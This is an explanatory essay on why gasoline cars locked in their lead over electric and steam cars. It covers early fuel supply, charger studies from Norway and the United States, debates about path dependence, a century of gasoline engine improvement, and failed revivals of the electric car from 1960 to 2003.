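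In the model, buyers cannot wait or consider what others will buy later, and nobody owns a technology, so nobody can cut its price to attract early users. A technology also improves only through its own use. This last simplification matters most for cars, because the batteries that eventually brought electric cars back improved in other products.

### When returns level off

In the example, every new user adds 0.1 to a technology's bonus, however many users it already has, so there is no limit to how much the loser may have to improve. Few real benefits keep growing this way. A driver who already passes a filling station every mile gains almost nothing from another one. Suppose instead that only the first 500 users add to the bonus, which then stays at 50. The table shows how much B must improve to win back its own supporters if it has no users left.

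| A's users | Returns never level off | Returns stop at 500 users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 998 | 48 |
| 1,000,000 | 99,998 | 48 |

When returns level off, B can also compete more easily after its first sales. Once B has 500 users, it receives the full bonus too, and buyers choose by taste and quality again. A niche or a temporary subsidy that brings in 500 users is therefore enough to cancel A's advantage, however many users A has. If returns never levelled off, B would have to match A's entire user base. Arthur notes that both technologies can share the market when returns level off. If the largest possible bonus is smaller than the taste gap, lock-in never happens, because no number of other users can outweigh a buyer's preference.

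Some benefits keep growing without limit, but more and more slowly. If each doubling of users added the same benefit, going from 1,000 users to a million would add that benefit only about ten times. Savings from manufacturing experience have a limit. If unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of production, the saving per unit can approach the original unit cost but never exceed it.

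### From cans to filling stations

Gasoline cars won before there were filling stations, so feedback between car sales and filling stations doesn't explain why they won. Motorists at first bought gasoline in cans from pharmacies and blacksmiths, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The Los Angeles Times (1996) describes drivers buying it by the bucket at dry goods stores or livery stables, then pouring it into the tank at home through a strainer and funnel. In Los Angeles, the Gilmore Oil Company also sold it door to door from horse-drawn tankers. For long trips, drivers had gasoline shipped ahead to stops on their route, often pharmacies that already sold kerosene and alcohol, according to Green Car Reports.

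Even the fuel pump predated the market for cars. Sylvanus Bowser patented one for kerosene and other light petroleum products in 1887, and his company later sold pumps for gasoline, according to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *First Gas Pump and Service Station*. The University of Vermont's *Curb* dates the first kerbside gasoline pumps, outside grocery and hardware stores, to 1905. Pumps gained hoses and meters over the next five years, according to the same source.

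*Turn of the century refueling* (Melaina, 2007) finds that filling stations became the main source of fuel only after gasoline cars had a firm market. A few stations opened around 1906 and 1907, according to the Petroleum History Institute, but their staff still mostly used buckets and funnels. Drivers also got fuel from barrels, home refuelling outfits, parking garages and hand carts. Melaina finds that these early methods together eased buyers' worries about running out. Gulf Refining later opened a drive-in station in Pittsburgh with attendants and free air and water.

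So filling stations were a result of gasoline's victory and cannot explain it, though they later added to its lead. Gasoline's early advantage came from a sales network that other customers had already paid for. A merchant who sold kerosene for lamps needed only a can and some shelf space to sell gasoline as well. In the model's terms, gasoline cars had much of their fuel-supply bonus before they had any users.

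For a time, the growing number of gasoline cars may have made each one slightly less attractive by raising the price of fuel. Foreman-Peck reports that American gasoline cost 11 to 14 cents a gallon until 1910 and had reached 17 cents by 1913. At the 1913 price, a car driven 3,000 miles a year at 16 miles per gallon would have cost about $6 to $11 a year more to fuel than at the earlier prices. Meanwhile, the price of a Model T was falling by hundreds of dollars, so cheaper production far outweighed more expensive fuel. In the longer run, rising demand also gave oil companies a reason to build refineries that turned more of each barrel into gasoline.

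### What helped every car and what helped only gasoline cars

Fuel was a small part of what grew up around the car. *Structure, agency and change in the car regime* (Marletto, 2011) reviews work by scholars who treat the car as a *regime*, a system of technologies, markets and rules that adapt to one another. One of them, Frank Geels, writes that by the 1930s the car industry was buying huge quantities of steel, glass, paint and tyres, and car use had boosted oil production and road building. Another, the economist Michael Best, argued in 1982 that people arrange their housing, work, shopping and recreation around the car until refusing to own one cuts them off from society.

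Most of this helped every kind of car. People who live in a suburb with no shops within walking distance have to buy a car, but it can be gasoline or electric. The table separates the benefits available to any car from those available only to gasoline cars.

| | Useful to any car | Useful only to gasoline cars |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel supply | Roadside sites with shops and parking | Pumps, storage tanks, tankers and refineries |
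| Roads | Paved roads, bridges and tunnels | Nothing, once other cars have enough range |
| Repair | Tyre, brake and body work | Skills and tools for engines, clutches and exhausts |
| Factories | Body making, painting and final assembly | Engine and gearbox plants |
| Suppliers | Steel, glass, tyres and lamps | Pistons, spark plugs and carburettors |
| Suburbs | A need for a car in most households | Long daily drives, while batteries are small |
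| Law | Licences, insurance and traffic rules | Rules for storing and selling fuel |

A company that wanted to sell electric cars a century later had to overcome only the items in the right-hand column, because its customers could already use everything in the middle column.

Some of these benefits favored gasoline cars at first but later helped electric cars too. In 1916 Congress began federal aid for state highways. Good roads between towns were little use to a driver whose car needed a night's charging after 90 miles, and Foreman-Peck lists better roads among the reasons why the American market for electric cars disappeared. Modern electric cars use the same kind of roads without difficulty. Suburbs also suited gasoline at first, because they lengthened people's drives, but a house with its own driveway is now one of the easiest places to charge a car.

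Even mass production was only partly tied to gasoline. Ford's moving assembly line could have built electric cars, and a rival could have copied it, but the rival had no cheap electric car that millions of people, many of them in the countryside, could use. The engine plants, however, were useless to an electric carmaker, and gasoline carmakers had already paid for them.

Governments and companies can also defend an established technology. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argues that industrial economies became locked into fossil fuels because technologies and institutions developed together, and that this holds back cleaner alternatives despite their apparent advantages. Marletto thinks leading companies' most important way to resist change is to influence public bodies and their policies. This protection belongs in the right-hand column, but it is much harder to measure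 than pumps or engine plants.

Marletto, who finished his review in 2010, expected the car industry to adapt by building hybrids. He considered a new electric regime, led by battery makers and power companies, a secondary possibility. Fifteen years later, a quarter of new cars worldwide were electric. Some of these were plug-in hybrids, so he was partly right, but the change went further than he expected. Counting roads, suburbs and car culture as protection for gasoline overstates how secure its position was.

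### What chargers reveal about the feedback

It is hard to work out a century later how many cars an extra gasoline pump helped to sell. But the same feedback now operates between electric cars and public chargers, and records of both are detailed enough to measure it.

Delacrétaz, Lanz and van Dijk (2021), in *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision*, studied all 422 Norwegian municipalities from 2010 to 2017. Over that period, new electric car registrations rose from about 90 a quarter to about 23,000, and the number of charging stations rose from around 640 to 2,194.

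Companies tend to build chargers where electric cars already sell well, so simply comparing places with many and few chargers would be misleading. Delacrétaz and colleagues therefore isolated the part of charger growth that local demand for electric cars had not caused. They did this by combining the amount of public parking in each municipality with the national trend in charger building, because a municipality with plenty of parking spaces can add chargers more easily when the whole country is building them.

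They found that 10% more charging stations raised electric car registrations by about 1.4% in a municipality with three stations, the average number. The effect was about 4.5% with 22 stations and about 10% with 100. An earlier study by Shanjun Li and colleagues estimated an effect of about 8% in 353 American metropolitan areas, which averaged 22 stations.

Delacrétaz and colleagues conclude that the first chargers matter most, in the sense that each adds more registrations than a later one. In a municipality that registers 100 electric cars a quarter, their estimates imply that one more station adds roughly four registrations a quarter if there are three stations already, two if there are 22, and one if there are 100. The percentages above seem to suggest the opposite because a 10% increase means ten more stations where there are a hundred, but less than one where there are three.

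The result is weaker evidence of levelling off than it first appears, because it compares networks of different sizes at the same level of sales, when sales actually grow along with the network. At around 100 stations, the estimates imply that doubling the network would at least double sales, so the benefits had not run out. That part of the curve is also the least reliable, because probably few municipalities had close to 100 stations. The method also assumes that parking affects electric car sales only through chargers. Places with more parking tend to be larger and may have taken up electric cars faster for other reasons, although adding population and housing type to the analysis barely changed the main result.

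Comparing stations with charging points, the individual sockets at a station, gives better evidence that returns level off. Adding 10% more points raised registrations by only about 0.9%, compared with 1.4% for 10% more stations. Drivers seem to care more about having somewhere to charge than about the number of sockets there. A country has only so many places where a driver might be stranded, so the benefit of covering new places must eventually run out.

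Delacrétaz and colleagues also tested the effect of a municipality's first chargers. Among municipalities that had none in 2010, they identified 47 that later got one station and 17 that got several within a year. They compared each with a mix of the 110 municipalities that never got a charger, weighted to match that municipality's earlier electric car sales. After two years, the places with one station had about 8 more electric cars than expected (22%), and those with several had about 14 more (46%).

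The evidence for single stations is only suggestive. A few municipalities account for much of the average gain, and the median gain after two years was under four cars. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if places without chargers had received one, about 12% of cases showed an effect at least as large. For places with several stations, the figure was 5%, but only eight of those 17 places could be followed for two years.

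Drivers also need chargers that fit their cars. Li (2019), in *Compatibility and Investment in the U.S. Electric Vehicle Market*, examined the American market from 2011 to 2015, when carmakers used three incompatible kinds of fast charger. Li built a statistical model of how people chose cars and how carmakers placed chargers, then simulated the same years with a single standard. In the simulation, carmakers sold 20.8% more electric cars, about 100,000, even though they built 2.8% fewer charging locations.

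The extra sales came from giving every driver access to all the stations, so in 2015 electric cars in the United States could still gain a lot from a larger usable network. But Li calculates that a planner who wanted the best result for society would have built 17.7% fewer locations than the carmakers did. Many of the stations were therefore worth less to society than they cost, and carmakers had built them partly to win buyers from one another. Gasoline never had this problem, because a can of gasoline worked in any gasoline car.

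Both studies cover young networks, so neither shows how many chargers are enough. They do suggest that much of the benefit comes from coverage, which has a limit. Gasoline must have reached that limit long before 2010. By then one more gasoline car made refuelling almost no easier, and electric cars faced a large but fixed disadvantage. Electric cars also had a head start, because owners could charge overnight from an ordinary socket. The power grid, which was missing in 1900, gave them an existing energy supply, as the kerosene trade had once done for gasoline cars.

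### Did the market get stuck with a worse car?

A self-reinforcing lead can protect a good technology as well as a bad one. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. They accept that early choices affect later ones, but they think economists have rarely shown that a market is stuck with something worse.

In *first-degree* path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A firm with old machinery, for example, will sensibly keep using it as long as running it costs less than buying and running a replacement. In *second-degree* path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. *Third-degree* path dependence is a real failure, because people knew or could have known that another option was better and had a workable way to get it, but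 did not switch to it.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that writers often prove one of the milder claims and then draw conclusions that only third-degree path dependence would support. Their main example is the contest between the VHS and Beta video recorder formats. If the formats were equally good, VHS's win did no harm. If Beta later turned out to be better, buyers were unlucky. The market failed only if buyers could have known that Beta was better and had a practical way to choose it together. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) conclude that claims of lock-in to inferior products have no empirical support in private markets, and that less is known about choices made outside markets.

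In judging whether a switch was practical, Liebowitz and Margolis include the cost of organising millions of people. This is reasonable, but it makes their position hard to refute, because they can explain any failure to switch by saying that switching must have cost too much.

Chargers provide a partial test of Liebowitz and Margolis's argument. Drivers were reluctant to buy electric cars without chargers, and independent companies had little reason to build chargers without electric cars to use them. As Liebowitz and Margolis would expect, carmakers broke the deadlock because they stood to profit. According to Li, Nissan and its partners developed a fast-charging standard alongside its electric car, the Leaf, and Tesla announced its own network three months after delivering the first Model S. But the carmakers' solution also produced three incompatible standards, and Li estimates that a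 single one would have been worth about $500 million to consumers.

A market can also go wrong because nobody tests the neglected option. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a 1991 model by the economist Robin Cowan, in which each trial of a technology improves it and shows people how good it is. Buyers who want the best product today keep choosing the one they know, and may never find out that the other one had more potential. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this would be a third-degree failure, because a planner could avoid it by paying for experiments. In cars, the danger was greatest after the First World War, when few engineers still had a commercial reason to find out how much electric cars could improve.

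Arthur and Foreman-Peck disagree about whether any of this applies to the car. Arthur dated gasoline's decisive advantage to between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline designs were temporarily better than steam cars. In his account, larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to gasoline, and the small lead could no longer be overturned. He thought steam might well have been better if it had been properly developed. He cited as support a 1970 study for NASA, which concluded that a steam system could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel.

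The dates do not fit this account. The American steam boom came after 1898, and in the 1899 count steam cars outnumbered gasoline cars by 745. Gasoline's early lead was therefore not decisive in the United States, and steam's lead did not last either. Foreman-Peck treats this as evidence against lock-in, because under lock-in steam's growing share should have led to further growth. He adds that lock-in should have shut out steam and electric cars at the same time, but an average of four American firms a year still began making electric cars between 1906 and 1914.

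Arthur's model can accommodate some of this. Engineers learned from foreign cars, so gasoline's worldwide lead may have been what mattered, and the French kept that lead large. Electric cars could also outlast steam cars if city drivers strongly preferred them, because a rival needs a larger lead to overcome a stronger preference. But then the model adds very little to what the cars' merits already explain about the years before 1904, because the feedbacks were still weak and the differences between the cars were large.

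Foreman-Peck concludes that history mattered in the motor industry for two or three decades, after which economic fundamentals took over. The feedbacks suggest nearly the opposite order, with fundamentals deciding the contest by about 1904 and most of what protected gasoline coming afterwards. His evidence on the contest itself is strong, but we can infer little from it about 1930, when an electric carmaker would have faced a national network of pumps, mechanics and engine plants.

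For most of the century, gasoline's dominance looks like first-degree or at most second-degree path dependence. Taalbi and Nielsen's simulations suggest that an earlier grid could have produced a divided market, but few people in 1905 could have known that. By the middle of the century gasoline's lead was well protected but hardly tested, because no rival had a battery good enough to compete. An essay on FindLaw points out that people can always go back to a technology they have given up, whereas an extinct animal cannot return when conditions change. Electric cars could return because people still knew how to build them and the batteries they needed were being improved elsewhere.

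The case for a third-degree failure is strongest for charging in the early 2010s and for pollution. Some drivers in the early 2010s would probably have been better off with an electric car if chargers had already been in place, and the Norwegian and American estimates suggest that the shortage of chargers reduced sales noticeably. Drivers who chose gasoline also did not pay for the harm their exhaust did to other people, so gasoline's success with private buyers cannot show that it was the best choice for society. Once the harm was known, governments could have taxed the pollution or paid for research on alternatives. How much they lost by waiting depends on how soon a better battery was possible.

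## A century of improvement in the gasoline engine

Pumps, mechanics and engine plants protected gasoline cars from their rivals, but the cars also kept getting better. The average new American vehicle took 15.6 seconds to reach 60 miles per hour in 1980 and 8.3 seconds in 2015, according to EPA (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency's report on vehicle trends. The 2015 vehicle also went 28% further on a gallon. Nearly all of these vehicles had combustion engines, so an electric car that only matched the acceleration of the average 1980 vehicle would have been much slower than its competitors by 2015.

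### Efficiency and compression

An engine's *thermal efficiency* is the share of its fuel's energy that it turns into useful work. The rest escapes as heat, mostly through the exhaust and the radiator. A 50% efficient engine burns half as much fuel as a 25% efficient one to do the same work.

The upper limit depends mainly on the compression ratio, which is the volume of the cylinder when the piston is at its lowest point divided by the volume when it is at its highest. Nikolaus Otto built the first successful four-stroke engine in 1876, and engineers still use an idealised version of its cycle to calculate the limit:

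efficiency = 1 − r^(1−k)

Here r is the compression ratio and k is the heat-capacity ratio of the gas, which is the heat needed to warm it by one degree at constant pressure divided by the heat needed at constant volume. For air, k is about 1.4.

In the ideal cycle, the piston compresses the gas, which multiplies its absolute temperature by r^(k−1). The fuel then adds its heat all at once. As the gas expands back to its original volume, its temperature falls by the same factor, so the heat left at the end is 1/r^(k−1) of the heat the fuel added. This heat leaves with the exhaust, and the engine turns the rest into work.

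Ford's Model T had a compression ratio of about 4, which gives an efficiency limit of 1 − 4^(−0.4) = 43%. At a ratio of 10 the limit is 1 − 10^(−0.4) = 60%, so the same fuel could do about 40% more work. Raising the ratio from 10 to 16 would add only another 7 percentage points.

Real engines fall well short of these limits. The hot gas in a cylinder has a lower k than cool air, and at k = 1.3 the limit for a ratio of 10 drops to 50%. Heat also leaks into the cylinder walls, and some of the fuel burns late, when the piston is on its way down. Friction wastes some of the remaining work. In gentle driving the engine also wastes work sucking air past a nearly closed throttle, which is why a powerful car gets such poor mileage in town.

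Otto's first engine had a compression ratio of about 2.5 and an efficiency of around 14%, less than half its theoretical maximum of 31%. Conventional car engines today typically reach 25 to 35%, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

### Leaded gasoline

Engineers could not raise the compression ratio much without making the engine knock. Compression heats the mixture of air and fuel, and if the mixture gets too hot, part of it explodes before the flame from the spark arrives. The shock makes a pinging noise and can wreck a piston. With the gasoline on sale around 1920, carmakers could not go far above the Model T's ratio.

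In 1921, Thomas Midgley, who worked at General Motors under Charles Kettering, the inventor of the electric starter, found that a very small dose of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923. Refiners also improved the gasoline itself, and by the late 1960s many American engines had compression ratios of 9 or 10.

The exhaust spread lead wherever people drove. Lead harms children's brains and raises adults' risk of heart disease. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1923 and 1924, so the danger was clear early on. The manufacturers suspended sales in 1925, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed the next year. Alcohol also prevented knock, but it had to be added in much larger amounts than lead. Leaded gasoline gave drivers a better engine for about half a century, but it harmed the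 health of everyone who breathed the exhaust.

### Clean air and electronic control

Equipment for cleaning up other pollutants eventually forced lead out of gasoline. In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut the carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in car exhaust by 90%. They responded mainly with the catalytic converter, a honeycomb thinly coated with platinum or similar metals, on which these gases react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. *Light-Duty Vehicle Trends Since 1975* dates the converter's general adoption in the United States to 1975.

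Lead coats the metals in a catalytic converter and stops it from working, so the new cars needed unleaded gasoline, which refiners had to supply. In 1985 the EPA set standards that cut the lead in the remaining leaded gasoline by 90%. Carmakers lowered compression ratios for a time to avoid knock, which lost some of the efficiency that lead had made possible.

Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove. A three-way converter removes them by using their oxygen to burn the other pollutants, but this works well only if the engine receives almost exactly 14.7 parts of air to one part of fuel by weight. A carburettor, in which the passing air draws fuel through a small jet, cannot hold the mixture that steady. Carmakers therefore put an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and connected it to a computer that adjusts electronic fuel injectors many times a second.

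The computer used to control pollution could also time the spark, and with a sensor that detects knock, it could delay the spark before the engine was damaged. Makers could then raise compression again without lead. In *Automobiles on Steroids*, an economic study of American cars, Knittel (2011) credits the switch from carburettors to injection with large gains in efficiency. He also cites Daniel Snow's finding that some of the knowledge from injection was used to improve the carburettors that injection was replacing.

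Most makers now spray fuel directly into the cylinder, where it cools the mixture as it evaporates, which further reduces knock. According to the EPA, 56% of new American vehicles in 2024 used only direct injection, and another 23% could switch between direct injection and the older method.

Direct injection also made turbochargers more practical. A turbocharger uses the exhaust to spin a turbine that pumps extra air into the engine. This lets a small engine burn enough fuel to match a large one's power when the driver needs it, while losing less energy to friction and the throttle in ordinary driving. But the extra pressure makes knock more likely, so turbochargers remained rare until carmakers could control the fuel and spark well. In 1980, about 1% of new American cars had a turbocharger or a supercharger, a similar pump that the engine drives directly. By 2024, 45% of all new vehicles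 had a turbocharger.

### Hybrids and the most efficient engines

A gasoline engine works best in a narrow range of speeds and loads, and in traffic it seldom runs in that range. A hybrid adds an electric motor and a battery to keep the engine closer to that range. The motor helps the car accelerate and can move it slowly with the engine off. When the driver brakes, the motor runs as a generator and recharges the battery with energy that ordinary brakes would waste as heat.

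Toyota began selling the Prius in Japan in 1997, and the first modern hybrid reached American buyers in 1999. A strong hybrid can drive on its electric motor alone for a while, while a mild hybrid's motor only helps the engine. According to the EPA, strong hybrids averaged 35.5 miles per gallon in 2024, against about 24 to 27 for gasoline vehicles without a hybrid system. Some of that gap exists because makers use hybrid systems more in some kinds of vehicle than in others, and because the average gasoline vehicle had more cylinders.

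A hybrid's electric motor supplies extra power, so engineers can design the engine for efficiency. Many of these engines use Miller valve timing, which closes the intake valve early or late so that the gas expands more than it was compressed. The most efficient car engines now in production are all made for hybrids. DieselNet's *Geely launches new i-HEV intelligent hybrid system* (2026) gives a peak thermal efficiency of 48.41% for an engine that the Chinese carmaker Geely launched in April 2026, up from 47.26% less than a year before. The engine holds the Guinness record for a production hybrid, according to newmobility.news' *Geely outclasses Toyota’s hybrids with world record in thermal efficiency* (2026).

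Dongfeng, another Chinese maker, reached a thermal efficiency of 48.09% in December 2025, according to The News Wheel's *Horse Powertrain Launches Hybrid Engine with 3.3L/100KM Efficiency*. The same article describes the H12, an engine from the supplier Horse Powertrain with an efficiency of 44.2%. Chery claims 48.57% but still has to set up series production, according to За рулем's *Представлен двигатель с самым высоким тепловым КПД в истории*.

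The table compares some of these engines with the Otto formula at k = 1.4.

| Engine | Compression ratio | Ideal efficiency | Actual efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's four-stroke engine, 1876 | 2.5 | 31% | about 14% |
| Typical conventional engine today | about 10 | 60% | 25–35% |
| Horse H12, for hybrids | 17 | 68% | 44.2% |
| Geely i-HEV, for hybrids, 2026 | 15.5 | 67% | 48.4% |

Geely's engine reaches nearly three quarters of its ideal efficiency, so higher compression explains only part of the progress since Otto. The H12 has a higher compression ratio than Geely's engine but is less efficient. Geely's engineers also cut friction losses by 16.3%, DieselNet reports.

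These records are peak values, which an engine reaches only at its best speed and load. Most of them come from the makers, though a Chinese test centre certified Dongfeng's figure, according to Notebookcheck. The difference between peak and everyday efficiency may explain why За рулем gives 38 to 45% for ordinary gasoline engines, well above the range in the table. Fuel economy on the road better shows what drivers gained.

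### The oil crisis and where the progress went

In 1973 Arab oil producers cut their exports, and gasoline became scarce and expensive. Congress responded in 1975 with fuel-economy standards, which set a minimum average for the new cars each maker sold. The minimum rose from 18 miles per gallon in 1978 to 27.5 in 1985. The average real-world fuel economy of all new vehicles, including pickups and vans, rose from 13.1 miles per gallon in 1975 to 22.0 in 1987, according to the EPA.

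At first, carmakers saved fuel partly by selling smaller cars. Between 1975 and 1980 the average new vehicle lost 832 pounds and about a quarter of its horsepower. Then gasoline became cheaper and the standards stopped rising. Weight and power went up again, buyers moved to sport utility vehicles, and by 2004 fuel economy had fallen to 19.3 miles per gallon.

A reader of those averages might think that engineers had stopped improving cars after 1987. Knittel set out to test this. He collected the fuel economy, weight, horsepower and torque (turning force) of nearly every model on sale in the United States from 1980 to 2006, about 27,000 observations in all, and fitted an equation of this form:

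ln(miles per gallon) = T + a ln(weight) + b ln(horsepower) + c ln(torque) + other features

The numbers a, b and c measure how much fuel economy a maker gives up for a heavier or more powerful car. T, which takes a different value each year, measures technical progress, because it rises when cars of the same weight and power go further on a gallon. Among passenger cars, 10% less weight was associated with about 4% better fuel economy, and 10% less horsepower with about 2.6%.

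Fuel economy rose by 15% from 1980 to 2006. Knittel concludes that it could have risen by nearly 60% if weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels. Carmakers used most of the technical progress to sell bigger and faster vehicles. The average horsepower of new passenger cars rose by 80% between 1980 and 2004, and light trucks, which include most sport utility vehicles, went from about 20% of sales to more than half.

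The 60% may be somewhat too high. Makers may have spent more on fuel-saving parts over the years, in which case some of the rise in T reflects that extra spending, although Knittel tested for this and thinks the effect is small. Nicholas Lutsey and Daniel Sperling, using yearly averages for all new vehicles, estimated that fuel economy would have risen 12% from 1987 to 2004 if weight, size and acceleration had stayed constant. Knittel's figures imply about 22% for those years. But even 12% means that cars were improving while average fuel economy fell.

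Progress was fastest in the early 1980s, at about 3.5% a year for passenger cars, against an average of 1.9% over the whole period. Gasoline was expensive at the same time as the standards were tightening, so 26 years of data cannot cleanly separate their effects. Knittel finds that progress is linked more robustly to gasoline prices than to the standards. The IEA credits the standards that followed the oil crisis with nearly doubling the fuel economy of conventional cars since 1975. This probably overstates their effect relative to that of prices.

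Much of the recent improvement in American fuel economy came from battery electric cars and plug-in hybrids. Average fuel economy reached a record 27.2 miles per gallon in 2024, or 25.6 without these cars. From 2019 to 2024 the average rose by 2.3 miles per gallon, but by only 1.0 without them, according to the EPA. Seven large makers improved their averages only because they sold more of these cars. Toyota's average improved even without them, partly because it sold more strong hybrids, and its next hybrids should use 15% less fuel (Chilton, 2026, *Toyota's Next Hybrids Will Sip 15% Less Gas*).

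### Why the laws left the engine in place

The clean-air law and the fuel-economy standards both set targets and let carmakers choose how to meet them. In 1975 carmakers had engine plants and engine designers, and no battery on sale would have let them do without either. A catalytic converter or fuel-injection system cost a few hundred dollars at most and fitted the cars they already made. Only the later zero-emission mandates set a requirement that gasoline engines could not meet.

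The improvements also made it harder for rivals to attract buyers. One reason to buy an electric car is to save on gasoline. Over 10,000 miles, the average new American vehicle of 1975 burned 763 gallons. The average 2024 vehicle without a plug burned 391, and the average strong hybrid burned 282. Better engines therefore cut the fuel an electric car could save by about half, and hybrids cut it by nearly two thirds. Cleaner exhaust also weakened the case for electric cars as a way to reduce smog.

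The gasoline engine improved fastest while electric cars were almost absent from the market. The pressure to improve it came from high fuel prices and regulation rather than from a strong rival. In the United States, the regulatory pressure is now mostly gone. The IEA reports that a law of July 2025 ended the penalties for missing the fuel-economy standards, and in February 2026 the EPA abolished its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles.

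### What better engines could not fix

Burning a gallon of gasoline produces nearly nine kilograms of carbon dioxide in any engine. A catalytic converter cannot remove it, because carbon dioxide is a product of complete combustion. A more efficient engine burns fewer gallons, but the possible savings are getting smaller. If Geely's engine reached the ideal efficiency of 67% for its compression ratio, it would still burn nearly three quarters as much fuel as it does now.

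Renewable fuel could help, since plants or industrial processes can take its carbon out of the air before the engine puts it back. Horse Powertrain says that a car with its H12 engine running on renewable fuel would emit 1.77 tonnes less carbon dioxide a year than a similar car on ordinary gasoline. The News Wheel notes that the exhaust still contains carbon dioxide and that the benefit depends on how producers make the fuel and how much they can supply.

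Electric cars were also far more energy-efficient by this time. American battery electric cars averaged the equivalent of 99.9 miles per gallon in 2024, nearly three times the figure for strong hybrids. This comparison overstates their advantage because it counts the electricity that goes into the car but not the fuel a power station may have burned to make it. But the electricity can come from wind or nuclear power instead without any change to the car, while a gasoline car would need a new fuel to make a similar switch.

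The gasoline engine was still setting efficiency records in 2026, nine years after sales of conventional cars peaked. Steady improvement was therefore a poor sign of how long the engine would hold the market, and the same caution applies to continuing gains in AI models.

### Did hybrids prolong the engine's life?

Hybrids gave established carmakers a reason to build electric drive systems. Their engineers had to design powerful motors, manage high-voltage batteries, and develop power electronics, the switches that control the current between battery and motor. All these skills carry over to battery electric cars. Drivers also got used to cars that pulled away silently on an electric motor.

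Hybrids did less to advance batteries. A strong hybrid needs only one or two kilowatt-hours of storage, while a battery electric car typically carries 50 or more, so even a popular hybrid created little demand for batteries. Most early hybrids also used nickel-metal hydride batteries rather than the lithium-ion batteries used in modern electric cars.

Japan has the longest experience with hybrids, which seem to have prolonged the use of gasoline engines there. In 2025, conventional hybrids, which cannot charge from the grid, made up about a third of Japanese car sales, according to the IEA. Electric cars made up less than 3%, compared with a quarter worldwide and almost 55% in China. If hybrids naturally led buyers to electric cars, Japan should have been among the first countries to switch.

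The IEA attributes Japan's sales mix to its carmakers' long-standing use of hybrids to meet fuel-economy rules. A company that can meet the rules by improving its engines has less reason to risk money on electric models. But many Japanese people also live in apartments with little private parking, and public charging is limited. Some hybrid buyers would otherwise have bought ordinary gasoline cars, so sales figures alone cannot show how many electric car sales hybrids prevented.

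In the United States, cars with only an engine also lost market share, falling 24 percentage points between 2016 and 2025, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group. Electric cars made up 9.6% of sales in 2025, so most of the lost share must have gone to hybrids, which have a motor and a battery but whose buyers still buy gasoline.

Not every carmaker needed hybrids as a step toward electric cars. Geely launched its first hybrid system only in 2021, newmobility.news reports, and Chinese makers became the leading producers of electric cars without Toyota's decades of experience with hybrids. Hybrids did make electric cars easier to engineer, but on balance they probably prolonged the use of the gasoline engine more than they hastened its replacement, especially at the companies that built the best hybrids.

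Plug-in hybrids count as electric cars but still have engines. They made up 35% of the world's electric car sales in 2025, and several of the record-breaking Chinese engines are meant for them. In 2025, Horse Powertrain also introduced a system for fitting an engine and gearbox into a car designed to run on a battery.

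## Why electric cars failed to return between 1960 and 2003

*The economics of the electric vehicle transition* (Eliott, Harper and Nguyen-Tien) describes electric car adoption as coming in waves that stalled and later revived. Between 1960 and 2003, smog, an oil embargo and a Californian law each pushed carmakers into building electric cars, but each time nearly all drivers kept buying gasoline ones. These failures show that a well-protected technology can survive a lot of pressure.

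### Smog and the prototypes of the 1960s

By 1960, electric vehicles survived mainly in jobs that required only short trips. They came to dominate golf courses and warehouses, as the Richmond Fed notes, and British dairies used them to deliver milk. None of these customers needed a lighter battery. In a forklift, the battery's weight is even useful because it balances the load.

Carmakers didn't need a better battery. They bought lead-acid batteries to start gasoline engines, and a cheap, heavy battery did that well. Eisler's *Materials Research, Super Batteries, and the Technopolitics of Electric Automobility* cites the historian Richard Schallenberg's view that civilian battery research in the United States stagnated for decades as a result. During the Cold War, only government agencies would pay for powerful new batteries, mostly for military use.

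When smog revived interest in electric cars, engineers still lacked good batteries. The Henney Kilowatt of 1959, a converted Renault with lead-acid batteries, sold fewer than a hundred units. In 1966 General Motors put silver-zinc batteries into a Chevrolet Corvair, which could then go 40 to 80 miles on a charge, but the batteries were extremely expensive and wore out after about a hundred charges. Ford's Comuta of 1967, a tiny city car, used lead-acid batteries again. Neither the electric Corvair nor the Comuta got past the prototype stage. General Motors also built two experimental steam cars in 1969, but neither went into production. The clean-air law of 1970 then set limits that carmakers could meet by adding catalytic converters to gasoline cars, which removed the main reason for these experiments.

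Ford's laboratory produced one important battery in this period. Batteries usually had solid plates in a liquid, but Joseph Kummer and Neill Weber put a solid ceramic between molten sodium and molten sulphur. The battery ran at 350°C and had to stay hot even in a parked car, or its contents would solidify. If the molten materials escaped and touched each other, they could explode. Ford had no plans to sell it. But the ceramic, a common furnace insulation, let ions (charged atoms) pass through it easily, and this discovery encouraged chemists to study how ions move in and out of solids, the process that lithium-ion batteries rely on.

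### The oil shock and the 1976 Act

The oil embargo of 1973 gave drivers a more direct reason to want an electric car than smog had. Start-ups responded before the government did. Sebring-Vanguard built just over 2,000 CitiCars in Florida between 1974 and 1977. These were wedge-shaped two-seaters with lead-acid batteries, a range of about 40 miles and a top speed below 40 miles per hour. Electraction made small batches of similar cars in Britain.

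In September 1976 Congress overrode President Gerald Ford's veto to pass the Electric and Hybrid Vehicle Research, Development, and Demonstration Act. The act required the federal energy research agency to develop electric vehicles and show that they could succeed commercially, with about 7,500 demonstration vehicles planned. Ford had argued that a large demonstration was premature until batteries improved.

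Ford's objection was reasonable, because the batteries were too heavy, and a demonstration could show drivers what an electric car was like without making its battery any lighter. The best lead-acid batteries stored 30 to 40 watt-hours per kilogram. A 30-kilowatt-hour pack, which would give a small car a useful range, weighed around 860 kilograms, more than one and a half times the weight of an entire Model T.

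Oil became cheap again in the early 1980s, and the programme lost its purpose. Eisler reports that the Reagan administration kept funding some advanced batteries and fuel cells (which make electricity from fuel without burning it), but mostly for stationary power rather than cars.

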